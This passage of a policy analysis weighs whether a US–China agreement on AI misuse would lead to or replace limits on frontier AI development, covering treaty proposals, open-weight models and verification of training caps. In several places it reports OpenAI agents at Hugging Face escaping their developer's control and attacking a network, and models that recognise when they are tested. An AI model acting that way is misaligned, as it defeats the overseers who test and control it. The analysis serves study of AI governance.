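By contrast, he doesn't consider the 2015 Paris Agreement clearly empty. Governments can choose their own climate policies, but they have to submit a more ambitious plan every five years, and many negotiators seriously wanted strong policy. Still, he thinks countries such as Saudi Arabia or Russia could use the agreement as an excuse for doing little at home.

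Dimitrov convincingly explains why governments create these bodies, but there is less evidence that they prevent stronger agreements. The forest treaty had failed to win enough support before the United States proposed the forum. Campaigners might have kept up the pressure without the forum, but ten years of pressure hadn't produced a treaty.

The climate case fits even less well. In 2010, a year after Copenhagen, governments adopted agreements in Cancún that Dimitrov himself calls very substantive, and the Paris Agreement followed five years later. The Copenhagen Accord may have delayed or weakened these agreements, but it did not prevent them.

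His position also affects how reliable his account of motives is. He has served on the European Union's delegation to climate talks since 2009, so he saw much that outsiders could not, but from the side that wanted stronger treaties.

### Would an AI misuse agreement be empty?

Whether a misuse agreement replaces development limits depends on what it requires. The US–China dialogue announced in September 2026 fits Dimitrov's definition more closely than a misuse agreement with binding duties would.

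| Dimitrov's test | UN Forum on Forests | US–China AI dialogue | Misuse agreement with binding duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it look like policy? | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Is it unable to make, carry out or fund policy? | Yes | Yes, judging by its published purpose | No |
| Did states deliberately make it powerless? | Yes, according to Dimitrov | Unknown | No |
| Do governments use it to deflect pressure for more? | Yes, according to Dimitrov | No clear case so far | Possibly, on loss of control |

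The dialogue's stated purpose is to exchange views. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a name as grand as the Copenhagen Accord's, but neither government claims that it sets rules. Unlike the governments behind the forest forum, which had spent years trying to agree on a treaty, Washington and Beijing were not negotiating a development limit, so they had no failed negotiation to hide.

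Kyle Chan's proposals fall between a dialogue and a binding agreement. His guidelines would be voluntary, but they could still have an effect if companies changed their models to follow them. His proposed exchange of information about attackers could also prevent some harm without any penalties.

A misuse agreement with real duties could still be a substitute for development limits. Dimitrov's examples of empty institutions do little about their own subject, but a misuse agreement could stop attacks and still give leaders an excuse to ignore loss of control, much as Dimitrov thinks some countries could use the Paris Agreement. Negotiators could make that excuse harder to use by stating in the text that the agreement doesn't address loss of control and by setting a date to discuss it. Zheng Lefeng's version, which leaves out national AI development by design, would make the excuse easier to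 use.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Open-weight models could make misuse a costly subject for negotiators instead of an easy one.

Common guardrails would reduce "safety arbitrage", Hass and Chan's term for the search for the least restrictive model, but only among models that companies run on their own servers. Attackers could still download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and use it where no company can see their requests, so exchanging information about suspicious users would not help either.

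To close this gap, governments would have to limit publication. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists export controls, security requirements, and restrictions on open source as possible parts of a non-proliferation agreement.

Those restrictions would require China to give up part of its strategy for spreading its technology, while the United States would give up much less. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish the weights of their leading models, which helps them win users and influence abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private. Chan expected Xi to ask for nearly the opposite at the May summit, a limit on American efforts to hold back the development and global expansion of Chinese AI.

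A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has already warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. American policy gives that suspicion some support. On 16 November, shortly before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. After the summit, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers were using them. An American request to publish fewer models could therefore easily look to Beijing like one more restriction.

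Dimitrov argues that the ozone treaties succeeded partly because only a few industries caused the damage, which made those industries easier to regulate and monitor. Climate change is harder because almost every part of society contributes to it. Training the most advanced AI resembles the ozone problem, since only a few companies can do it. Misuse of published models is more like climate change, because anyone with suitable hardware could be responsible. Governments have stronger reasons to resist limits on training than rules against misuse, but they would have fewer organisations to monitor under training limits.

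MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid the dispute by keeping open-source policy out of the talks, along with export controls and access to American models. This would preserve goodwill, but attackers could still use open-source models, one of their easiest options.

The same choice weakens the substitution argument, because its mechanisms can't all apply fully to the same agreement. An agreement that ignores open-weight models may be nearly empty but uses little diplomatic capital, while one that restricts them uses more but contains real policy. The worst outcome would resemble the forest talks, in which governments argued for years and then created an empty institution to cover the failure.

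Even a damaging dispute might be useful. A development limit would also apply to companies that publish their models, so the two countries would have to face the disagreement eventually. They could start with a narrow rule requiring developers, before publishing a model's weights, to test whether it helps people make pathogens. Agreeing on this would settle part of a later negotiation. But if they failed, officials in Beijing who were undecided about safety talks might conclude that the suspicions were right. The failed attempt would then have made a development limit less likely.

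## Two other views: negotiate loss of control now, or stop at misuse

The stepping-stone and substitution arguments both assume that governments will deal with misuse first. Some people reject that order because they think loss of control can't wait. Others would accept an agreement on misuse, or an exchange of technical practice, but want cooperation to end there.

### Talking about loss of control now

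*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) makes the most practical case for talking now. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, published it shortly before American and Chinese officials were due to discuss AI in September. "Pacing the frontier" means moderating how fast companies develop the most capable AI. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called for this in an open letter, without specifying how it would work.

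The think tank proposes five results for the talks:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety warnings
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify pacing in the future
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that companies and governments should publish their research on keeping AI under control
- a statement by the two presidents about the risk of losing control.

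None of these would limit AI development, so the proposal is also a first step, and it differs from Kyle Chan's or Zheng Lefeng's mainly in its subject. American officials would begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and take questions from the Chinese side. They would then ask directly whether China was open to pacing. Misuse talks might eventually reach the same question, but only if someone widened their scope.

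The phrase "genuine security threat" comes from a post by China's state broadcaster, which wanted Washington to distinguish such threats from technological competition. The broadcaster also demanded proof that any rules would work equally well against American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met that demand. Washington had already delayed or restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, while exempting Chinese open-weight models. Those measures covered releasing models, not training them, but Washington imposed them on its own companies without any agreement with China.

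Washington had also proposed a smaller plan in which American and Chinese companies would "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The Center considers this insufficient because the recent incidents were severe and AI is developing quickly. The Hugging Face case supports that judgement, because the company responsible for policing the agents had lost control of them.

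The Center believes serious talks don't require mutual trust, as long as both governments understand how severe the danger is. A rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power. The Center suspects that Beijing worries less about Chinese laboratories than about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. That would give Beijing a good reason to talk and to want limits on American companies, but a weaker reason to accept limits on Chinese ones.

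A simple game shows when self-interest is enough. Two governments each choose whether to train a more capable model or stop. A government that trains alone gains a lead worth 30 points, and its rival loses 30. Each training programme also carries a risk of loss of control, which lowers both governments' scores by the same amount. The table shows one government's score at two levels of risk, using invented numbers.

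| This government | Its rival | Result if each programme's danger costs 10 | Result if it costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 0 | 0 |
| Trains | Stops | 20 | −10 |
| Stops | Trains | −40 | −70 |
| Trains | Trains | −20 | −80 |

When the danger means a loss of 10, both governments would rather stop together than train together. But each does better by training, whatever the other does, so an agreement would need a way to detect cheating. When the loss is 40, each government stops even without an agreement. Understanding the danger is enough to produce restraint only if the danger outweighs the value of the lead. Below that point, self-interest can lead governments to negotiate, which is all the Center claims, but a limit would not last without verification.

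*Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a six-day visit to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, before that year's first Trump–Xi summit. The three American specialists wanted to test whether Chinese counterparts would discuss loss of control, and they raised it at two forums and in private meetings with researchers, officials and people from industry. Steven Kelly, a former White House cybersecurity official, presented a method for spotting early warning signs that borrows from intelligence work. Karson Elmgren explained how developers could use other AI to help monitor complex systems, and Mark Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. The three came home convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue.

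Their experience suggests that people can discuss loss of control without a misuse agreement in place, but it is weak evidence about whether governments would agree to limits. The three held no government office, and they don't report what any Chinese official would accept. They also met many of their counterparts at conferences, which probably attract people who already favour cooperation.

Negotiating over loss of control now could still spoil an easier deal on misuse. If Beijing took questions about pacing as an attempt to slow China down, it might leave the misuse talks too. The Center sees "little downside" in asking, and events so far are consistent with that. In September the two governments agreed on an incident channel and further dialogue. In November Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that they should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to a Chinese state news report cited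 in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But neither government is known to have asked the other for a limit, so the riskiest part of the Center's advice is still untested.

### Going straight to a halt

The draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 goes far beyond talks, and its halt could last for decades. Besides capping new training runs, it would ban post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains. It would also restrict research into more capable or more efficient AI, because better methods would let developers get around a cap on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design behind today's language models cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress.

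The United States and China would initially be the only members of the council that governs the agreement. A party with credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked if it resumed dangerous development.

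Under these enforcement rules, the council would decide whether a party had broken the agreement and whether a strike had been justified. Since the council works by consensus between two members, either could apparently block a finding against itself. The agreement would then constrain smaller countries more than the two countries that lead in AI.

That structure is a revision. An earlier version, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, proposed a new international agency with a 15-country council that would decide most matters by majority vote. The November 2025 version gave control to the United States and China and relied more on their intelligence services. The version Scher and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2026 keeps the coalition led by the two countries.

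MIRI has also become more open to smaller first steps. In a note to the earlier draft, it declined to recommend them because it thought the situation was already out of hand and might not become clearer in time. The November 2025 report describes six stages, though it calls them a "hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". They would start with a joint declaration by the two presidents, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, hospitals or elections. Both countries would begin tracking chips. Later they would exchange confidential information about their most consequential AI systems and notify each other before major training runs, and only after that would they negotiate limits.

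So even the fullest plan for a halt can proceed in stages, but the first is not a misuse agreement. The promise about cyberattacks restrains the two governments themselves, and tracking chips prepares for a cap on training. MIRI does list some misuse measures that governments could take today, such as working with China on standards for testing whether open-weight models help people make biological weapons. That kind of cooperation alone would leave most of the preparation for a halt undone.

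The obvious objection is that no government will sign. MIRI replies that this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could change minds quickly. Abecassis, a co-author of the draft, compares the proposed coalition to military alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat, but those allies already agreed on the threat. The Hugging Face break-in was the sort of near miss MIRI has in mind, and the governments responded with a warning line and a dialogue they had already been planning. A worse accident might persuade them to agree to a limit. A finished draft would then save time, but the accident would be the main reason for the limit.

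### Talks that stop short of limits

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published a week before the May 2026 summit, contains the most direct warning against going further. The American think tank supports hotlines, voluntary norms and regular talks, but fears that productive talks can "drift into binding constraints" that hold back only the countries that keep their word.

Its first example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which five powers limited the tonnage of their battleships. They planned their navies around those limits for about a decade, until Japan renounced the treaty in 1934 and then built without restriction. The second is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street thinks AI would be harder to police than battleships because it has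 nothing as easy to measure as tonnage.

Both cases show that a country can exploit limits that others respect. But the governments in both set out to restrict weapons, so neither case shows talks drifting into limits. R Street's own example of useful dialogue, the Moscow–Washington hotline, remained a channel for communication, which counts against the fear of drift.

The comparisons also leave out what would have happened without the treaties. Without naval limits, Japan could have built warships freely from 1922, so its later withdrawal doesn't prove that the limits left the other powers worse off. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so its restraint didn't begin with the treaty. R Street makes a stronger point about measurement when it argues that a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what the model can do. MIRI's draft relies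 on counts of computation and chips instead, so the objection to that draft depends on how well inspectors could track them.

MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid drift by making the dialogue "not a negotiation at all". Each government would hear about the other's methods and decide for itself what to adopt, and neither would accept a safeguard in return for a concession. MacCarthy and Schonander call this "parallel" action, a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their model is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. They say the two governments negotiated when and how to announce it, but each had its own reasons for the policy.

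Some others have broader aims for the talks. Chris McGuire wants them to lead to some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American AI, while the industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes for shared red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander would allow red lines or restrictions on releasing models "eventually", once confidence had grown. They don't rule out regulatory cooperation either, but want it in separate talks.

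With parallel action, neither government has to defend a concession at home, but each adopts only the safeguards it would adopt alone. In the game above, with the danger at 10, both would share their findings and keep training. Sharing could still matter if it changed their estimates of the danger. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by the Center for American Progress, thinks the United States can influence China by honestly showing what it observes and how it responds. If the evidence raised both governments' estimates from 10 to 40, both would stop without a bargain.

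Talks without commitments also make stalling easy. After the November summit, Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, said that Beijing had achieved its goal "to keep dragging things out and keep talking", according to bdnews24's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). He was describing relations as a whole, not AI in particular. The talks also did not keep Washington from acting, since its tighter chip restrictions took effect on the day the two presidents met.

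### "China won't pause"

On 8 September 2026, Scott Bessent gave a simpler argument against limits. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," he said, quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. At the same Washington event, he warned that America's defence budget would not protect it if China pulled ahead. According to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*, he seemed to be addressing Americans who oppose data centres near their homes. Eight days later, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the United States was open to discussing shared risks with China. Bessent could support such a discussion as long as it stopped short of a pause.

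Bessent has a point that the United States could lose its lead if it stopped alone. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. But they conclude that the two countries must stop together, not that the United States must keep going, as Bessent does.

His argument assumes that China would not agree to a pause. It leaves open whether he would accept one if China did agree and inspectors could check it. The Center for American Progress suggests that Chinese cooperation might change his position, but admits that it might not. An earlier remark suggests it would not. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that in May Bessent said he did not think there would be talks if China were leading, and that he planned to spread American practices and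 values to the rest of the world. A government that sees its lead as the basis for talks has little reason to negotiate that lead away. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that on 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

### Advertising an agreement as a first step

R Street Institute agrees with the stepping-stone view that early cooperation could lead to limits, but thinks those limits would be harmful. This makes B_L, the benefit of a limit, negative in the formula for the value of a misuse agreement. Suppose a supporter and an opponent of limits both value the misuse agreement itself at 10, but the supporter values a development limit at 100 and the opponent values it at −100.

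| Expected rise in the chance of a limit | Value of the misuse agreement to the supporter | Value to the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 2 percentage points | 12 | 8 |
| 10 percentage points | 20 | 0 |
| 20 percentage points | 30 | −10 |

Both would sign a misuse agreement that they expected to lead to no further limits. But if campaigners convinced everyone that it would raise the chance of a loss-of-control limit by 20 percentage points, the opponent would have reason to block it, despite also wanting to prevent terrorist attacks. Successfully promoting the agreement as a first step can therefore create the resistance that stops it.

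An opponent who can't block a misuse agreement can still weaken it. R Street urges negotiators to avoid formal frameworks, binding commitments and verifiable metrics "at all costs". A development limit would need all of these, but a serious misuse agreement would need some of them too. Without a binding duty, for example, neither government could insist that the other's companies refuse to help users make pathogens. Trying to prevent future limits could therefore leave people less protected against misuse in the meantime.

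Advertising a misuse agreement as a first step could also confirm Beijing's suspicion that pressure on open-source models is, in MacCarthy and Schonander's word, a "backdoor" restraint on China's competitiveness. MIRI's staged plan is already public, and opponents in either country could cite it as proof that small steps are meant to lead to the plan's final stage.

There is no clear case yet in which advertising an AI agreement as a first step toward further limits weakened it. Trump and Bessent had their own reasons to oppose limits, and those are enough to explain why the talks stayed modest. Better evidence would be drafts or negotiators' accounts showing that officials removed a clause because they feared what it might lead to.

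Advertising a misuse agreement as a first step can also win support. People who worry mainly about loss of control have more reason to campaign for an agreement on terrorism if they expect further limits to follow. But their support matters most where they have influence over the decision. In late 2026 the American president opposed limits, while many of the people calling for them worked outside government. Under those conditions, advertising the agreement as a first step probably loses more support than it gains.

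Supporters could keep quiet about their hope that a misuse agreement will lead to limits on AI development, but they would look dishonest if opponents found out. It would be safer to say that any such limit would require a separate agreement, which each government could refuse. Opponents might still worry that the first agreement would change people's minds. Strict separation would also make it harder to reuse the misuse agreement's staff and procedures, which are among the main reasons to expect it to help with later limits.

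## Which misuse checks could also verify limits on AI development

If governments set up checks against AI misuse, they might later use the same checks to enforce a limit on AI development. That would support the view that misuse agreements are a first step toward such limits, because *verification* (checking that another party is keeping an agreement) is among the hardest parts of any limit. But most misuse checks are designed to catch bad customers and rely on the company and its government being honest, while checks on a development limit have to work even when the company or the government cheats.

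*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes three kinds of actor who might break a limit: a government with a secret project, an established AI company that generally obeys the law, and a rogue academic or small group with few resources. Misuse checks should work best against small groups, which most resemble the terrorists and criminals that a misuse agreement targets. Governments are the hardest to catch and could do the most damage to an agreement.

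### Checks on customers and other outsiders

Companies that sell access to AI models or rent out computing power can verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. A cloud provider also knows how much computing power each customer rents, so it could report a start-up that rented enough chips to train a model above a legal threshold. A company that trains in its own data centres has no outside provider to report it. Governments could require providers to report their own workloads too, but would then be relying on the providers' honesty.

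Designers of international limits give these customer checks a small role. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for enforcing or verifying AI agreements. Only two include customer checks at computing providers, while seven include a register of AI chip locations. The paper classes customer checks as a way to control known facilities, not to find hidden ones. Identity checks at companies that sell access to finished models are even less useful, because they show who uses a model but not how anyone trains new models.

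DNA screening could not verify a limit on AI development, because DNA orders contain no information about AI training. Companies that make DNA to order can compare a requested sequence with those of known pathogens and refuse suspicious orders. That might stop an attacker even after an AI model had helped design a pathogen.

The exchange of information about attackers that Kyle Chan proposes could also cover people who smuggle chips or try to assemble illegal clusters. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. In their draft treaty, they suggest that police could pose as chip sellers to catch such buyers, and that software updates could make chips report their location. They expect both methods to work mainly against private groups. A government could decline the update, and it would be unlikely to report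 its own engineers as threat actors.

### Checks on models and their developers

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run *classifiers*, separate programs that scan what users ask and what the model answers. A classifier that looks for questions about pathogens could also look for attempts to do forbidden AI research. Scher thinks companies would have only "a small difficulty" in adding such research to their lists of prohibited uses. It would be much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the classifier covers everything the company's chips do, including the work of its own staff. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would need this proof for nearly every cluster that could run one.

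Protecting a model's weights against theft carries over more easily, because the same defenses apply whether the thief is a terrorist who might want help with a weapon or a secret research project that might want a capable model to do its research. Scher doubts that company security could keep out a well-resourced government, so a development limit might need stronger protection than a misuse agreement. Good security also doesn't show how a company trained its models.

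Tests for dangerous capabilities come closest to verifying both misuse rules and development limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by RAND researchers, argues that "much of the verification problem is the same" whatever the rule. Inspectors have to establish which model, data and code a developer used, and then they can run whatever test the rule requires. One of the paper's examples is a misuse rule that would require developers, before deploying a new model widely, to measure how much it helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. Two governments that verified this rule on each other's territory would have built much of what they need to verify a development limit.

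Current testing arrangements are far less demanding. In June 2026 Donald Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the American government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. According to the GCSP article, the scheme concentrates on cybersecurity and rules out mandatory licences. The government would get access after the developer had trained the model and perhaps used it internally for months. Verifying a limit on development would require earlier access, as well as access to models that the developer never intends to release.

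Tests also have technical weaknesses. An unexplained jump in ability could suggest that someone broke a limit, but Scher notes that researchers can't reliably predict what a given amount of training will produce. Some models can tell when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to trust. Scher would therefore treat a surprising score as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

Incident reporting already covers both misuse and loss of control in some places. The GCSP article reports that California requires developers to disclose critical safety incidents, including stolen weights and loss of control, and that New York's law sets a deadline of about 72 hours. Officials could use one form and one telephone line for both risks. But a forbidden training run that goes smoothly is not an incident, so governments would have to separately require developers to report large training runs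 before they start.

| Misuse check | What it shows | Use for a development limit |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks at cloud providers | Who rents computing power, and how much | Reusable if extended to the provider's own workloads |
| Customer checks at model providers | Who uses a finished model | Not reusable for a cap on training |
| DNA screening | Who orders dangerous sequences | Not reusable |
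| Refusals and classifiers | What users ask a model to do | Reusable if extended to AI research and to the developer's staff |
| Data on attackers | Which outsiders try to misuse models | Reusable if extended to chip smuggling, but only against private groups |
| Protection of weights | Whether outsiders could steal a model | Reusable as it stands against private thieves, but gives no evidence about training |
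| Tests before release | What a submitted model can do | Reusable if extended to unreleased models |
| Incident reporting | What has gone wrong, if the developer admits it | Reusable if extended to planned training runs |

Several of these checks would exist without a misuse agreement. Companies already run classifiers, and American states have passed reporting laws. An agreement would add the most by giving foreign officials a right to see the results, which domestic rules don't provide.

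### What inspectors would need for a development limit

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that developers have truthfully described the computing they declare, and that nobody is doing large amounts of undeclared computing. Most of the misuse checks above could help only with the first task.

A limit on AI development would start with an inventory of advanced chips. In Scher and colleagues' draft, each government submits a register of its clusters with the location, type and quantity of the chips and, where available, their serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Tracking them is feasible because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make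 the special memory AI chips need.

Chips that buyers already own are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch had identified the buildings that house just 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but might leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

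Export controls may do more than a misuse agreement to produce the tools for verifying limits on AI development. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and what for. It looks for methods that the United States could introduce within about a year, and suggests that they could also help monitor future AI agreements. The United States wants these checks because it is competing with China, so it would probably develop them with or without a misuse agreement. But China might distrust equipment that the United States designed to deny it chips.

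Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. Scher and colleagues would station inspectors at large data centres, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power use and network traffic. Training with current methods requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so slower cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared task to see whether it gives the same result. If they still couldn't tell what a cluster was being used for, its owner would have to switch it off.

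Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet in a form that two rivals would trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster. This would give inspectors raw evidence of what the cluster computed, but it wouldn't help them find undeclared clusters. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring built into chips would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to visit in person. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as possible today but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), because physical access can often make up for immature technology if governments are willing to grant it.

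Inspectors would also need access to models during training and internal use, which checks that begin at release would not give them. Under the draft treaty, a developer planning a medium-sized training run would have to show inspectors its code and data beforehand. The inspectors could later request copies of the unfinished model, test it and order a pause if they found worrying abilities.

Research is the hardest thing to monitor. According to a study that Scher cites, about half of the technical improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Instead, inspectors might interview researchers, review code with the help of AI, or place auditors inside AI companies. This is more manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands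 of people can advance the most capable AI. But AI systems are taking over part of the research, and a government can make more copies of those systems without hiring anyone.

### A secret training run by a government that reports every terrorist

Suppose two governments have signed both a misuse agreement and a cap on training. One of them could train a model above the cap in a hidden data centre while still reporting every terrorist who tries to misuse its models, screening customers, testing its companies' products and answering every call on the incident line.

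The misuse checks would probably not expose a government's secret training run on its own chips. No cloud provider would have a customer to report. The model would have no outside users, so there would be no suspicious prompts to share and no release to trigger a test. If the training went well, there would also be no incident to report, and the other government would receive only accurate reports about terrorists.

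It would have a better chance of finding the data centre itself, though that depends on the size of the cluster and the height of the cap. The table compares the cap of 10^24 FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft with a looser cap of 10^26. The times for the lower cap come from their estimates, and those for the higher cap are a hundred times longer. The signs that might reveal a site come mostly from Koopmanschap and Barten.

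| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Cooling towers, which are unusual on such a small building |
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | 12 days | A very large site that uses as much power as a small city |

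A government could break the lower cap in 12 days with 1,000 chips, in a building that satellites would probably miss. It would need about 10,000 chips and 10 megawatts of power to break the higher cap within four months. Satellites can usually spot a site of that size if nobody is hiding it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a determined government might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the upper end would be difficult. A higher cap is therefore easier to verify, but it allows developers to train more capable models.

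Chip records might also expose the project. If a factory's sales didn't match a country's register, inspectors could ask where the missing chips had gone. The draft treaty allows them to visit a suspected site within 24 hours, but the United States or China could veto a visit to its own territory. Countries may also leave inspection rights unused even when nobody can block them. Scher points out that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand short-notice inspections of any site in another member state, but none ever has.

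Scher expects spies and whistleblowers to be the most effective means of finding secret projects. He suggests paying informants, as the American financial regulator does with 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and offering asylum to their families. A misuse agreement could help if it created a protected channel for reporting companies that ignored dangerous customers, because governments could then open that channel to reports of secret training. But an engineer on a military project would take a much greater risk than an employee reporting a careless company, and Baker and colleagues note that success would depend on how many people knew the secret and how loyal they were.

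In this example, the misuse agreement hardly changes the chance of catching the government. If a private group had instead trained the model on rented or smuggled chips, customer checks and shared data on attackers might have exposed it early.

### Stolen models, cyberattacks and unreleased systems

The risks of misuse and loss of control overlap most where both depend on the same AI ability. A model that can break into computer networks on its own could help a criminal gang, or it could escape its developer's control and attack a network nobody had told it to attack, much as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. A test that measured this ability would help prevent both, and so would a rule requiring developers to isolate such models during testing.

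*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a paper on what American and Chinese experts can safely discuss, lists testing for dangerous capabilities among the practices worth comparing. Its examples include a model's potential for misuse, its ability to manipulate people and its tendency to seek power. Misuse potential matters mainly to a misuse agreement and power-seeking mainly to loss of control, but the same team could test for all three. Adding tests for loss-of-control risks to an existing set would probably cost much less than building a new testing programme.

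Stolen weights become more important to both misuse and loss of control as AI improves. At present, a secret project needs skilled researchers as well as chips. Scher expects that once AI can do most AI research, chips and a sufficiently capable model may be enough. Stealing such a model, which a misuse agreement treats as a crime, could then let a secret project do without human researchers. Publishing the model's weights would make protection against theft pointless.

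Misuse checks that cover only outside users can't verify limits on what a developer does with its own unreleased systems. A company may use a new model for months to write code and design the next one before any customer sees it, and a loss of control might do the most harm during that time. Governments could close part of this gap by defining misuse to include anything an AI system does without permission, even inside the company. Companies would then have to report on their own staff and systems, which is close to what a development limit requires and would probably meet the same resistance.

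### Equipment, methods and people

A misuse agreement would provide very little of the equipment needed to verify a limit on AI development. Inspectors would need chip registers, power meters, devices that record network traffic and secure places to analyse the results. Terrorists can do harm with a model that runs on a few chips, so counter-terrorism gives governments little reason to install such equipment in each other's largest data centres. Methods would carry over somewhat better, especially tests of what a model can do and classifiers that scan how people use it.

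The people and procedures used to check for misuse carry over best to limits on AI development. Baker and colleagues describe six approaches to verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence work. These need relatively little preparation, while those that use chips and monitoring devices still require substantial research. Officials who had handled confidential reports about misuse would already know how to protect a source who reported a breach of development limits.

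They would also have practice in sharing information without giving away secrets. Guest and Williams warn that even safety discussions can help a rival, because some techniques that make a model safer also make it more useful, but they think experts can still compare testing procedures, lessons from regulation and ways to detect unusual behaviour in AI systems. Inspectors enforcing a development limit would face the same risk of revealing secrets every day, with much more sensitive information.

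But the main technical obstacle to a development limit is finding hidden chips and data centres, not a lack of experienced officials. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail, and Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge. A misuse agreement would prepare governments for the easier work of checking what companies declare, but it would give them little more reason to believe that a rival was obeying a limit.

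A misuse agreement could do much more if governments verified it as strictly as they would a limit on AI development. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires tests before wide deployment. To verify it that strictly, inspectors would examine large data centres and trace how developers had trained their models. But governments have little to gain from cheating on a promise to stop terrorists, so they have little reason to pay for intrusive checks or admit foreign inspectors.

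## Rules against nuclear terrorism and their effect on state arsenals

The closest precedent for a misuse agreement is the set of rules against nuclear terrorism. States that intended to keep their own nuclear weapons have agreed on several sets of rules to stop terrorists from getting them. None of these rules has developed into a limit on state arsenals. The substitution view predicts this, but the same thing would have happened if the nuclear powers had never been willing to accept such limits. The treaty texts and diplomats' speeches during the negotiations help distinguish the two explanations.

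### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) binds every UN member and forbids states from helping non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must pass and enforce laws against anyone who tries to make, acquire, move or use such weapons, and against anyone who assists or finances the attempt. They must also account for and guard the weapons and related materials, and control their borders and exports.

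The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which excludes a government weapons laboratory. An AI agreement that copied this definition would also exclude a company that trains its models with its government's permission.

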